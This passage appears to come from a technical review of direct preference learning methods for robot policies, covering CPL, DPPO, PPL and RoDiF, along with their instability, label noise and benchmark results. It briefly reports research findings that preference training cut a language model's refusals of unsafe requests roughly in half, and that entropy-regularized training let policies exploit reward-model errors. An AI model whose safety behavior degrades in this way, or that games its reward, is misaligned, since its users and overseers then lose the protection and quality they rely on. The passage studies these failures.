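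The assumption that the reward is linear is also hard to check. Yang and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the features to the true rewards and found the smallest error, 0.0004, for that same room. But the reward there is almost always zero in the data, so predicting zero everywhere would also give a small error.

Two-stage methods can offer firmer guarantees. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy and a reward model against each other. This makes the reward model provably conservative, so the policy gains less from the model's errors outside the data. DPPO and OPPO address the same problem by staying close to recorded behavior, but without a bound on how much performance this loses.

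## What makes direct training unstable, and what steadies it?

The loss in contrastive preference learning (CPL) does not keep the policy close to recorded behavior unless researchers modify it to do so. It depends only on the difference between two segments' scores, and very different policies can produce the same difference.

### Many policies with the same loss

Hejna and colleagues show this by rewriting CPL as logistic regression, with log π(a|s) for every state-action pair collected in one vector. Each comparison is a row with γᵗ at the pairs in the preferred segment, −γᵗ at those in the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the difference between the two segments' scores, up to the factor α. If there are fewer rows than state-action pairs, some changes to the policy leave every difference unchanged.

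The simplest example has one state and three actions. People compared only the first two, and each won half the time. The loss is lowest whenever those two actions are equally likely, so the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize it, even though the second policy mostly takes an action that nobody compared. If the first action had won every time, the loss would have no minimum.

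Probabilities have to add up to 1, which removes some of this freedom, but actions outside the data can absorb the remaining probability. Hejna and colleagues prove that this also happens in larger problems, as long as each affected state has at least one action that isn't in the data, which is always true when actions are continuous.

Robot datasets have far too few independent comparisons to determine a separate value for each recorded step. One of Hejna and colleagues' datasets has 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 segments, each 64 steps long, which gives 10,000 equations for 1.28 million steps. Their other dataset compares every possible pair of 2,500 ranked segments, which yields about 3.1 million comparisons. But each comparison is a difference between two segment scores, so together they determine at most 2,499 independent numbers for 160,000 steps. A neural network gives similar outputs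 in similar states, so a real policy has less freedom than these counts suggest, but training still isn't guaranteed to produce a policy that favors recorded actions.

Inverse preference learning uses a squared penalty to select one solution. Hejna and colleagues instead took the bias regularizer λ from DPPO. With S⁺ and S⁻ as the scores of the preferred and rejected segments, the loss becomes

−log logistic(S⁺ − λS⁻)

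In the three-action example, at λ = 0.5 and α = 1, this loss is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so the two policies no longer tie. The reason is easier to see after rearranging the difference:

S⁺ − λS⁻ = (1 − λ)S⁺ + λ(S⁺ − S⁻)

The first part is behavior cloning of the preferred segment, and the second is the original comparison. At λ = 0.5, the two parts have equal weight.

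Hejna and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, when two comparisons have the same plain loss, λ breaks the tie by giving a lower regularized loss to the one whose segments are more likely. The proposition doesn't cover a policy that can keep lowering its loss by changing during training, and with continuous actions the policy can change a lot.

### How far a continuous policy can move

Suppose a policy's steering commands follow a bell curve with mean μ, which the network chooses, and a fixed variance σ². (In this example, μ is not the reference policy and σ is not a segment.) In some state, people prefer action a⁺ to action a⁻. The log-density of an action a is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the gap between the two is

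log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s) = [(a⁺ − a⁻)/σ²] × [μ − (a⁺ + a⁻)/2]

The μ² terms cancel, so the gap is linear in μ, with slope (a⁺ − a⁻)/σ². A larger gap always lowers the loss, so μ can move without limit.

On MetaWorld, Hejna and colleagues fixed the variance and used −‖μ − a‖² as the log-probability, which corresponds to σ² = 0.5. The table shows the result for a⁺ = 0.2 and a⁻ = −0.2, without the constant term.

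| Mean μ | Preferred action's log-density | Rejected action's log-density | Gap | Gap with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −1.44 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −23.04 | −27.04 | 4.00 | −9.52 |

Once μ passes 0.2, the preferred action becomes less likely too, but the rejected action's log-density falls faster, so the plain gap keeps growing.

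With the bias regularizer, the squares no longer cancel, and the gap has a peak:

μ = (a⁺ − λa⁻)/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.5 the peak is at 0.6, so the mean passes the preferred action by the full distance between the two actions. The peak would be at 0.24 for λ = 0.1 and at 1.4 for λ = 0.75. The person's choice suggests only that steering further right is better than steering left, which is equally compatible with a best action of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.6. λ alone determines that the policy ends up at 0.6.

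DPPO doesn't overshoot in this example because it uses plain distances instead of squared ones. Moving past a⁺ adds the same amount to both distances, but λ gives the rejected one less weight, so the loss is lowest exactly at a⁺. Without λ, as An and colleagues point out, their score stays the same when both distances grow equally. With squared distances, moving further past a⁺ would lower the loss, so λ would have more to counteract.

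When labels contradict each other, the plain loss has a minimum, but it may be at an odd value of the policy's mean, μ. If people choose a⁺ 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at μ = 1.25 for α = 1, and at μ = 12.5 for α = 0.1, the value Hejna and colleagues used. With a fixed variance, the policy can represent a stronger preference only by moving its mean. Long segments reduce the problem. If the same choice comes up at all 64 steps, a mean of about 0.2 is enough at α = 0.1.

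### Segments from different states

So far both actions came from the same state. Two segments usually visit different states, and the policy has a separate mean in each. For segments of one step, the regularized gap at σ² = 0.5 and α = 1 is, apart from a constant,

−(μ₁ − a⁺)² + λ(μ₂ − a⁻)²

where μ₁ is the mean in the preferred segment's state and μ₂ is the mean in the rejected segment's state. The first term is highest at μ₁ = a⁺, as it should be. The second has no upper limit. It grows as μ₂ moves away from a⁻ in either direction, and λ only makes it grow more slowly. The bias regularizer therefore can't bound the policy in states that appear only in rejected segments. DPPO's plain distances have the same problem.

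The comparison also doesn't show which way to change the command. When the robot knocks the can over in clip B, training makes that command less likely by moving the policy's mean away from it. The new command could be gentler, higher or even harder, depending on which side of the recorded command the mean was on.

Several things slow the drift. Updates shrink as the policy assigns more probability to the correct ranking. Neighboring states also share a network, so a mean that drifts in one state shifts the means in others, including some from preferred segments, and this raises the loss. Labeling more pairs should help as well, because a segment that loses one comparison may win another. When Hejna and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per segment in a fixed set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide. They attribute the gain to more informative contrasts.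 A segment that loses every comparison still provides no signal to counter the drift.

### Narrow policies and bounded commands

On the hopping and walking tasks, Hejna and colleagues let the network learn the variance too, so the loss can also fall by shrinking the variance. With μ at the preferred action, 0.2, the plain gap is 0.16 at σ² = 0.5 but 8 at σ² = 0.01. The mean can stay where it is, which is safer than diverging, but the policy becomes almost certain from one label. The bias regularizer doesn't prevent this, because the density at the center of the curve rises without limit as the curve narrows.

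A lower limit on the variance would prevent the collapse. Hejna and colleagues found such a limit crucial for one of their reinforcement learning baselines, where they kept the standard deviation at 0.5 or more.

Robot commands also have physical limits, often scaled to run from −1 to 1. If the network's output layer enforces them, the mean μ stops at 1, and a robot that should steer gently to the right turns as sharply as it can. If the controller clips commands after they leave the network, the loss doesn't account for the clipping, so the mean can keep growing while the robot's behavior stays the same. Later comparisons then can't change the behavior until they bring the mean back within the limits.

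### When the preferred option becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred options even as training lowers the preference loss. It is benign if the lost probability goes to options that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Researchers found that direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a language model less likely to give the preferred answer, even when it is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from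 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs that are too similar. The network represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so the update that separates them acts mainly on the difference between their representations. Words that lie far along that difference gain the most probability, whatever they mean. In the same way, the mean of the bell-curve policy moves along a⁺ − a⁻, and actions farther in that direction become more likely. If behavior cloning has already placed the mean at a⁺, displacement starts with the first update.

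Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a cloning term to the loss. Discarding pairs would be a bigger loss for robot researchers, because they often have only a few hundred labels. It would also remove useful information, since the proof that CPL finds the best policy relies on pairs that differ in a single action.

### Displacement on a real robot

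*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on a two-armed robot that fits cosmetics containers into a holder. Whenever the robot was about to fail, an operator returned it to an earlier state and demonstrated the right motion, so the failed attempt and the correction started from the same state. The policy generates motions by gradually transforming random noise. Its probabilities are hard to compute, so the researchers used its training error instead. An action's implicit reward is positive if the policy's error on that action is lower than the reference policy's, and negative if it is higher.

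Under plain DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred actions dropped below zero and kept falling, to around −100. Their reward stayed above that of the rejected actions, so the loss did not reveal the problem. The table shows the robot's success rates, in percent, after one round of training, with objects in familiar positions and in regions absent from its original training.

| Training loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
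|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 90 | 75 |
| DPO | 13 | 5 |
| DPO and cloning | 87 | 70 |
| DPO and proximal regularizer | 88 | 81 |
| DPO, cloning and proximal regularizer | 94 | 91 |

Adding behavior cloning to DPO kept the robot from failing, but it did slightly worse than with cloning alone. Cloning kept the implicit reward of preferred actions high, but the implicit reward of rejected actions kept falling without limit. This can't happen when both actions share a state and the policy's distribution over actions is a bell curve with a fixed width. A more flexible policy can keep making the rejected action less likely while the preferred one stays likely.

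The proximal regularizer stops both kinds of drift. Wu and colleagues adapted it from *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), which argues that DPO's loss already contains a regularizer, but in an oversimplified form that leaves absolute probabilities undetermined. For each action in a pair, with implicit reward r, it adds the penalty

−½[log logistic(r) + log logistic(−r)]

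The penalty on each reward r is lowest at r = 0 and, for large rewards of either sign, grows by about 0.5 per unit of reward. If the two rewards could vary freely, DPO's loss alone would have no minimum, but adding the penalties would create one at about 0.75 for the preferred action and −0.75 for the rejected one.

This is the clearest evidence of displacement in control, but it comes from one task and 40 pairs of attempts, and a rise in training error only roughly measures a fall in probability.

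*PrefPI* (2026) reports similar instability in a DPO baseline that collected new comparisons every round on simulated robot arms. Training could lower the loss by increasing the error on rejected attempts without getting better at the preferred ones. The researchers capped the contribution of rejected attempts, penalized any excess, replaced the reference policy each round with the latest policy, and limited the size of updates. Training became much steadier, but they made the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered.

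Neither work tested CPL. Hejna and colleagues report its success rates, which can't show whether preferred segments became less likely along the way.

### Cloning and reference policies

Hejna and colleagues usually trained the policy by behavior cloning on all the segments before using the comparisons. Pretraining doesn't change which policies minimize the loss, but it changes where the search begins, and that can be enough to steady training. If cloning leaves the three-action policy at (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), an even split of labels does not push it toward (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

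Pretraining helped on some MetaWorld tasks and hurt on others. The results suggest that it helps most where actions outside the data do the most damage. Pretraining used 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps, so a policy without it may have had more time to learn from comparisons.

A stronger measure is to keep a cloning term in the loss throughout training. The preference loss can't fall below zero, and the cloning penalty grows with the square of the distance from the recorded action, so moving the policy's mean action farther and farther away eventually raises the total loss. This holds even in states that appear only in rejected segments. But cloning every segment also pulls the policy toward rejected actions.

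Hejna and colleagues tested this version and another with a reference policy, but the bias regularizer did best overall. They varied λ on only one task, opening a drawer. CPL generally did well there at every value, although better tuning would have raised its score. So the missing bound in rejected states may do little harm on these simulated tasks, at least if training stops at the right time.

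A policy can still drift when DPO uses a reference policy. The objective behind DPO penalizes leaving the reference, but the DPO loss compares the two policies only at recorded actions. In the bell-curve example, the reference policy adds a constant to the gap and leaves its slope unchanged, so μ can still drift. The reference does affect where the policy settles when people's labels conflict, but it doesn't give the loss a minimum when they all agree. Wu and colleagues' plain DPO collapsed despite having a reference policy, and Hejna and colleagues used λ = 0.75 alongside theirs.

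### Entropy without a reference policy

CPL's derivation rewards randomness, or entropy, which might itself be expected to steady training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a related idea by training language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using online reinforcement learning on a reward model. One version of the training penalized departure from a reference policy, and the other rewarded entropy instead.

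At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with the reference policy works well, the entropy version overoptimized at every model size, meaning that the policy exploited errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the middle one still failed at a twentieth. The smallest model did about as well without the entropy reward, so the lower learning rate was responsible for the improvement. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the stable ones.

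This is weak evidence about robots trained with CPL. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once. Their policies kept producing new text for a reward model to score and could exploit that model, whereas CPL learns from fixed recordings without a reward model. CPL also never calculates an entropy reward, which appears only in its derivation.

Their theory offers some reassurance, because they show that SimPO, a language-model method that works well offline without a reference policy, comes from the same maximum-entropy objective. SimPO's loss is CPL's loss for single steps from a shared state, with an adjustment for length and a required margin between the two answers. They suspect that the fixed data and the margin partly substitute for a reference policy, but plain CPL has only the fixed data.

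A reference policy works well in online training, but not as well in the DPO loss. Online, the penalty is computed on the actions the policy currently takes, so it rises as soon as the policy drifts toward new ones. The DPO loss is computed only on actions in the preference dataset, so the same drift can go unpenalized.

### Stopping in time

If a loss has no minimum, the number of training steps affects how far the policy drifts. Hejna and colleagues say that CPL can easily overfit, and they report the peak of its learning curve. In the tests without images, they ran 25 episodes every 5,000 steps, averaged the success rate over eight neighboring checkpoints and then over runs, and took the highest value. They scored the other methods the same way. Reporting the peak assumes that a user could stop training near it.

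The comparisons alone may not show where the peak is. In the bell-curve example, the loss falls as μ increases, and any μ above 0 ranks the pair correctly. A policy's mean could therefore drift from 0.2 to 5 while its accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed perfect. Hejna and colleagues used success rates instead, which required about 2,500 episodes per run. At 20 seconds per episode, that would take a real robot about 14 hours.

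It would take fewer resources to track the log-probability of preferred actions in held-out comparisons, which falls once the mean has passed them. This check would miss the failure Wu and colleagues saw with DPO and cloning, which affected only the rejected actions, so it makes sense to track both.

### Negatives from outside the data

Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, build on CPL but start from recordings of successes and failures rather than human comparisons. They add synthetic rejected examples of behavior outside the data, and train the policy to favor successful behavior over both these examples and the recorded failures.

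Papernotes' online summary of the method describes two ways of making the rejected examples. One adds a little random noise to each successful action. The other keeps the state from the successful recording but replaces the action with the one from the most similar state in a failed attempt.

Both compare preferred and rejected actions in the same state, which removes the unbounded term for states seen only in rejected segments. Noise also places negatives on both sides of the preferred action. If a⁺ is 0.2 and the negatives are 0.1 and 0.3, one comparison pushes the mean up and the other pushes it down. The loss is then lowest at 0.2, even without λ. Wu and colleagues also compare actions in the same state, by constructing a corrective motion for states along each failed attempt.

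Qiu and colleagues report substantial improvements over existing methods on tasks where rewards are rare. By Papernotes' figures, their method scored 119.1 on a simulated hand turning a pen, against 100.1 for CPL, and 16.3 against 3.6 on opening a door. On one hopping dataset, its success rate was 98.4%, against 0% for CPL. However, CPL learned to hop well in Hejna and colleagues' own tests with human labels, so the labels or the tuning may explain part of that gap. The performance of Qiu and colleagues' method reportedly changed little with λ or the amount of noise.

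Noisy negatives contain no new information about which actions are bad, so their effect is close to cloning the successes. Using them also assumes that a slightly altered action is worse, which is wrong wherever a task tolerates some variation. In human comparisons, the preferred segment may be only the better of two failures, and surrounding its actions with negatives would then keep the policy close to a mediocre attempt.

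## What happens when the compared behavior came from poor policies or the labels are wrong?

When a robot's policy is poor, a person comparing two clips of its behavior may have to pick the better of two failures. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) scores both clips by the optimal advantages of their actions, as if an optimal policy took over after each step. Cho and colleagues object that this fails to distinguish a poor policy from bad luck. Their alternative, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), labels each clip with the policy that produced it.

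### Two policies, opposite preferences

Their example has two policies and two places the robot could go next. The optimal policy does better from the first place, where it earns 20. A poor policy does better from the second, where it earns 10. To complete the example, suppose that the optimal policy would earn 15 from the second place and the poor policy nothing from the first. The best possible result is 20, so the regrets are:

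| Policy that carries on | Regret of going to the first place | Regret of going to the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 5 |
| Poor | 20 | 10 |

CPL uses the top row for every clip, while PPL uses the row for the policy in the clip.

A person who judges clips by what the robot will go on to achieve prefers the first place when the clips show the optimal policy and the second place when they show the poor one. Both answers are consistent with the optimal policy going to the first place, but only if the learner knows which policy was acting. Cho and colleagues argue that a learner without this information attributes the contradiction to randomness in the environment and may conclude that the second place is better. CPL has no model of the environment, so it treats the answers as inconsistent and fits the majority. If most clips show the poor policy, the robot learns to go to the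 wrong place.

The objection applies only if people judge this way. Someone who gives full credit for a promising position, no matter who is in it, prefers the first place in every clip, so CPL learns the right policy.

### The cost of being a poor policy

To use the bottom row, PPL needs Q under the behavior policy b. In the maximum-entropy framework, the Policy Deviation Theorem gives its distance from Q\* without a critic:

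Q\*(s,a) − Q_b(s,a) = α E[γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + …]

Here KL₁ is the KL divergence between b and the optimal policy in the next state, KL₂ is the divergence in the state after that, and E averages over futures in which b keeps acting. The theorem holds because following b for one step and then acting optimally lowers value by exactly α times the divergence in that state. A robot that keeps following b loses value this way in every state it visits.

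Suppose the gripper is at the can and one decision remains. The optimal policy grips with probability 0.9 and swipes with probability 0.1, while the clumsy robot does each half the time. The divergence is 0.51. With α = 1 and no discounting, moving the gripper up to the can is therefore worth 0.51 less to the clumsy robot than to an expert. If the optimal policy makes that move with probability 0.8, CPL scores it log 0.8 = −0.22 for either robot, while PPL scores it −0.22 for the expert and −0.73 for the clumsy robot.

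The score contains only policies. Cho and colleagues prove that all reward functions with the same optimal policy imply the same regret, so the loss needs neither a reward nor a value network. As in CPL, training substitutes the learned policy for the optimal one. The added term, which Cho and colleagues call contrastive KL regularization, then moves the learned policy toward the behavior policy of the preferred segment and away from that of the rejected segment.

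The PPL paper gives no general proof that its method recovers the best policy from poor data. PPL converges to the best policy if every preferred segment came from that policy, but the paper says this rarely holds in practice. To improve beyond the recorded behavior, it recommends running new policies and collecting more comparisons.

### Looking ahead within the clip

The exact term would require running every behavior policy forward from every recorded step. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the segment as a single sample of what b would do, and look only L steps ahead. Apart from the factor α, the score of step t becomes

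log π(aₜ|sₜ) − (1/L) Σ log[b(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ)/π(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ)]

where l runs from 1 to L. At L = 0 there is no second term, and PPL is the same as CPL.

In the earlier two-step clip, the policy gave the leftward drift a log-probability of −1.5 and the grip −0.5, for a CPL score of −2. Suppose the behavior policy gripped with probability 0.3, a log-probability of −1.2. With L = 1, the estimated penalty on the drift is −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the clip's score to −1.3. A true KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate from one action can be, so the penalty is reliable only as an average over many steps.

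Old recordings often don't include the behavior policy's probabilities. When they don't, Cho and colleagues use a pseudo-label, which assumes that the behavior policy took each recorded action with probability 1. The grip's log-probability under b becomes 0, the penalty becomes 0.5, and the clip's score becomes −2.5.

With pseudo-labels, the formula contains no information about the behavior policy. It counts most log-probabilities twice, once at their own step and again in shares of 1/L across the L steps before. Those in the first L steps of a segment count less than twice. This is nearly the same as running CPL with α doubled.

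Even when b is known, log b in this formula doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The policy label therefore changes how large a gap the learned policy has to produce between two segments, but not which actions it makes more likely. The paper's appendix also gives a version that compares whole distributions at each recorded state. The label has a larger effect in that version, because the policy can learn from everything b might have done rather than from one noisy action.

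### Tests on uniform and mixed data

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six MetaWorld tasks. Their uniform data came from partly trained policies that succeeded about half the time, with random noise added to the actions. The mixed data also included data from policies that succeeded 20% of the time. In the dense setting they compared all pairs of segments, and in the sparse setting they used one comparison per segment. The table shows success rates in percent, and the averages are calculated from the scores for each task.

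| Tasks and data | Cloning preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking, uniform, dense | 39.7 | 22.7 | 62.0 | 83.5 |
| Bin Picking, mixed, dense | 18.5 | 1.2 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| All six, uniform, dense | 58.4 | 50.9 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| All six, mixed, dense | 42.7 | 34.1 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| All six, uniform, sparse | 55.4 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| All six, mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 66.2 |

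PPL has the best average on every dataset, with about 6.3% of P-IQL's parameters. But much of its lead over P-IQL comes from Bin Picking, and without that task the lead shrinks to between 0.7 and 4.5 points. P-IQL beat PPL in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset: all four for Door Open and three each for Plate Slide and Sweep Into. On Door Open, PPL had the highest return but often failed the task, which Cho and colleagues blame on a badly designed reward.

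With dense comparisons, mixing in worse policies lowered performance by an average of 10.7 points for PPL, 10.4 for P-IQL (the two-stage pipeline) and 16.8 for CPL. With sparse comparisons, PPL dropped only about 6 points, while the other two dropped about 11 each. So PPL was less affected by poor data than P-IQL only when comparisons were sparse.

### Why CPL did so badly

In these results, CPL did worse on average than cloning the preferred segments, but it nearly matched PPL when Cho and colleagues ran both methods on the original CPL datasets. There, CPL averaged 64% and PPL 65% with dense comparisons, and 62% and 63% with sparse ones. On Bin Picking, CPL scored 76.0 on the original dense data but 22.7 on the new uniform data. The policies that generated both datasets succeeded about half the time, so poor behavior policies alone can't explain the drop.

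The new tests differed from the original ones in several other ways. Hejna and colleagues retrained their labeling critic on all the recordings to reduce its errors. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. They also kept the steps after each success, which the original code cut so that successful behavior wouldn't dominate the segments. They list dropout, a common guard against overfitting, as 0.25 for reproducing the CPL results and zero otherwise, although they also say they changed only the dataset. All the methods in the new tests used the same labels, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but we can't tell from it which change hurt CPL.

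The labels also don't seem to follow PPL's own model of human judgment. A program assigned them using the critic of an expert policy with a 100% success rate. That critic values a move by what the expert would do next, so the labels are closer to the optimal advantage than to regret under the behavior policy. PPL's higher scores therefore aren't evidence that people take the robot's later mistakes into account.

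On uniform data, PPL with the true policy labels led CPL by 17 points, and replacing those labels with pseudo-labels lowered PPL's average only slightly. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than knowing the behavior policy. On mixed data, PPL did substantially worse with pseudo-labels than with true labels, which is the best evidence that the policy labels themselves help.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapted PPL to language models trained with a reference policy and found a similar pattern. When one model had written all the training answers, pseudo-labels worked as well as true labels. On a set of school math problems, the smaller of the two models trained scored 80.7% with pseudo-labels and 80.5% with true ones. When four models had written the answers, true labels raised the win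 rate on a chat benchmark from 35.0% to 36.6% for the smaller model and from 51.7% to 55.1% for the larger one.

Kim and colleagues also concede that the original argument is less direct for language models, where the next state is always the old text plus the new text, so bad luck can't be mistaken for a bad policy. They defend regret on other grounds, mainly that people imagine how an unfinished attempt will continue. The concession also applies to MetaWorld, because its simulated physics is largely deterministic. A task where grips slip by chance would be a better test of PPL's central claim.

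### Learning online

The behavior policy is always known in online training, because the robot has just run it. Cho and colleagues compared an online version of PPL with PEBBLE, a two-stage method from 2021 that starts by exploring without labels. PPL started from scratch and skipped the bias regularizer, since fresh data can correct a policy that drifts toward untested actions. PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE on five MetaWorld tasks, using the same number of comparisons per task and 8.8% as many parameters.

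In PPL, one segment in each pair came from the latest policy and the other from one of the last 25 policies. The program favored segments from the latest policy according to their estimated regret. Cho and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how they selected comparisons. PPL also collected labels throughout training, while reward-based methods collect most of theirs early. That suits a program better than a person, who would have to stay available for the whole run.

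### Labels that are simply wrong

PPL assumes that a person's answer is reliable as long as the learner knows which policy produced the behavior, but people sometimes answer wrongly. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) cite realistic label error rates of 5% to 38% and note that few researchers have studied such errors in preference-based reinforcement learning.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent answers, but mainly on close pairs. If one clip scores 5 points higher than the other, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of less than 1%. But a tired person is just as likely to press the wrong button on an easy pair as on a close one. With a 5-point gap, a wrong label has a direct preference optimization (DPO) loss of about 5 and pushes the policy about as strongly as any label can, so mistakes on easy pairs do the most damage.

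One remedy is to correct the loss for a known error rate ε. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, uses

[(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information. The equality holds only if ε is the labeler's true error rate, which nobody knows exactly.

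### Counting votes instead of trusting every label

*RoDiF* needs only an upper limit c (γ in the paper) on the share of wrong labels. It treats each comparison as a vote for the policies that agree with it, and accepts any policy that wins at least a share 1 − c of the N votes. If it instead ruled out every policy that disagreed with any comparison, a single wrong label would eliminate the right policy. With voting, the right policy always passes if no more than a share c of the labels is wrong. Some wrong policies may pass too, and a larger c lets in more of them.

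Training needs a smooth version of this rule. If gᵢ is the usual DPO gap for comparison i, in favor of the preferred option, the loss is roughly

−log logistic[Σ logistic(gᵢ) − (1 − c)N]

With ten comparisons and c = 0.3, the threshold is seven votes. A policy with seven votes has a loss of 0.69, one with eight has 0.31, and one with all ten has 0.05, so satisfying the last few labels reduces the loss very little. Each vote also levels off, so when the policy contradicts a label by 5 points, that label's vote changes about 150 times more slowly than the DPO loss would, and the label has little influence on the policy.

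Part of the robustness may come from stopping early. A policy that starts at the reference policy has a gap of zero on every pair, so each pair's vote starts at 0.5. At c = 0.45, the average vote only has to rise to a little over 0.55 before the loss becomes small.

The researchers derived the loss for two actions in the same state, but applied it to whole attempts by comparing them step by step. This assumes that every action in the better attempt is better than the action at the same step in the worse one. The two attempts have usually reached different states by the step being compared, so the values of those states no longer cancel in the loss.

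### How much corruption RoDiF tolerates

The experiments used five simulated tasks and pretrained diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The researchers wanted to steer each policy toward one way of doing the task, such as passing obstacles on the left. They paired every attempt that used the preferred way with every attempt that didn't, then reversed a random share of the labels. The table shows how often the policy behaved in the preferred way, in percent.

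| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Pushing blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sorting blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Aligning a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stacking blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Wrong labels did little harm to RoDiF on most tasks, though it never changed sorting behavior much, even with clean labels. The aligning and stacking scores are imprecise because each evaluation used 20 attempts. A standard DPO loss with otherwise identical settings did about as well as RoDiF on clean labels but fell behind as errors increased. In a further test on pushing, RoDiF kept working until about 45% of the labels were wrong. Past 50%, it correctly learned the opposite behavior, which most labels then favored.

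*RoDiF* also compares its method with three variants of DPO, apparently on the obstacle task, since the RoDiF scores match. With 30% of labels wrong, RoDiF showed the preferred behavior 84% of the time, four points less than with clean labels. CPO went from 69% with clean labels to 71%, IPO from 63% to 58%, and SimPO from 43% to 21%. RoDiF therefore performed best on this task with both clean and wrong labels, but it was no more tolerant of errors than CPO. None of the three variants was designed specifically for reversed labels.

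These errors do less harm because of how the researchers built the pairs. On the obstacle task, each of 20 good attempts appears in 20 comparisons, so with 30% of labels reversed, a good attempt still wins about 14 of them. But a person who misjudges a clip because the gripper is hidden may get every comparison with that clip wrong. On two of the tasks, the researchers also adjusted c to the error rate they had introduced, which they couldn't do with real people. On the other three, they kept c at 0.45, which is a more realistic test, and performance also held up.

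### What is known for Gaussian policies

RoDiF's loss uses only log-probability ratios, so it could also train the simpler Gaussian policies used in most CPL experiments, but its researchers didn't test this. The CPL results from Cho and colleagues suggest that noisy labels hurt the performance of Gaussian policies, though the data changed too. Yang and colleagues report that FB-PbRL is robust to noisy preferences, but it trains its policy with a Q-function, so CPL may not be as robust.

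In theory, the damage from wrong labels depends on how often the comparisons overlap. In the earlier steering example, if the same pair has many labels and 20% are wrong, the policy's mean still moves in the right direction. But if the state appears in only one comparison and its label is wrong, only what the network has learned from similar states can counteract the error. Wrong labels should therefore do the most damage in sparse datasets, where each segment has one comparison.

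The correction for a known error rate could make a Gaussian policy less stable. For a single label with ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 at a gap of 1 and −3.3 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling without limit as the gap grows, whereas the ordinary loss levels off at zero. Training with the corrected loss therefore pushes the policy's mean even harder in the direction that widens the gap, unless an opposing label for a similar pair counteracts the push.

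Two-stage methods have more ways to guard against errors. Rajaram and colleagues' method ignores the pairings, learns what the preferred clips have in common, and rewards behavior that resembles them. Its scores stayed stable with up to 20% of labels wrong, while some baselines lost as much as 73% on particular datasets. With 40% of labels wrong, every method got worse. *TREND* (2025) handles labels from vision-language models, up to 40% of which can be wrong, by training three reward models that select reliable comparisons for one another. CPL has no separate network that could do this checking, but DPPO's preference predictor could, because it learns from the human labels before the policy does.

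## Do direct methods match the two-stage pipeline on robot benchmarks?

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) beat the two-stage pipeline in most of its own tests, where a program labeled preferences by comparing the segments' regret. With human labels, no direct method has a clear lead, partly because papers report very different scores for the same two-stage baseline. When the recordings contain little good behavior, two-stage methods have sometimes done much better than direct ones.

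### CPL with labels from an oracle

For each of six MetaWorld tasks, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes, and cut random 64-step segments from them. The labels came from an oracle, a program that estimated each segment's regret with the critic of an expert policy that always succeeded. In the dense dataset, the oracle compared every pair among 2,500 segments. In the sparse dataset, it compared 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs. The policy received either the state, meaning the simulator's own numbers, such as object positions, or 64 × 64 images.

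Each cell in the table gives CPL's success rate, then P-IQL's, in percent. The averages are calculated from the six tasks.

| Data | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, dense | 80.0 / 70.6 | 24.5 / 16.2 | 80.0 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 71.1 | 61.1 / 49.6 | 70.4 / 60.6 | 66.6 / 56.2 |
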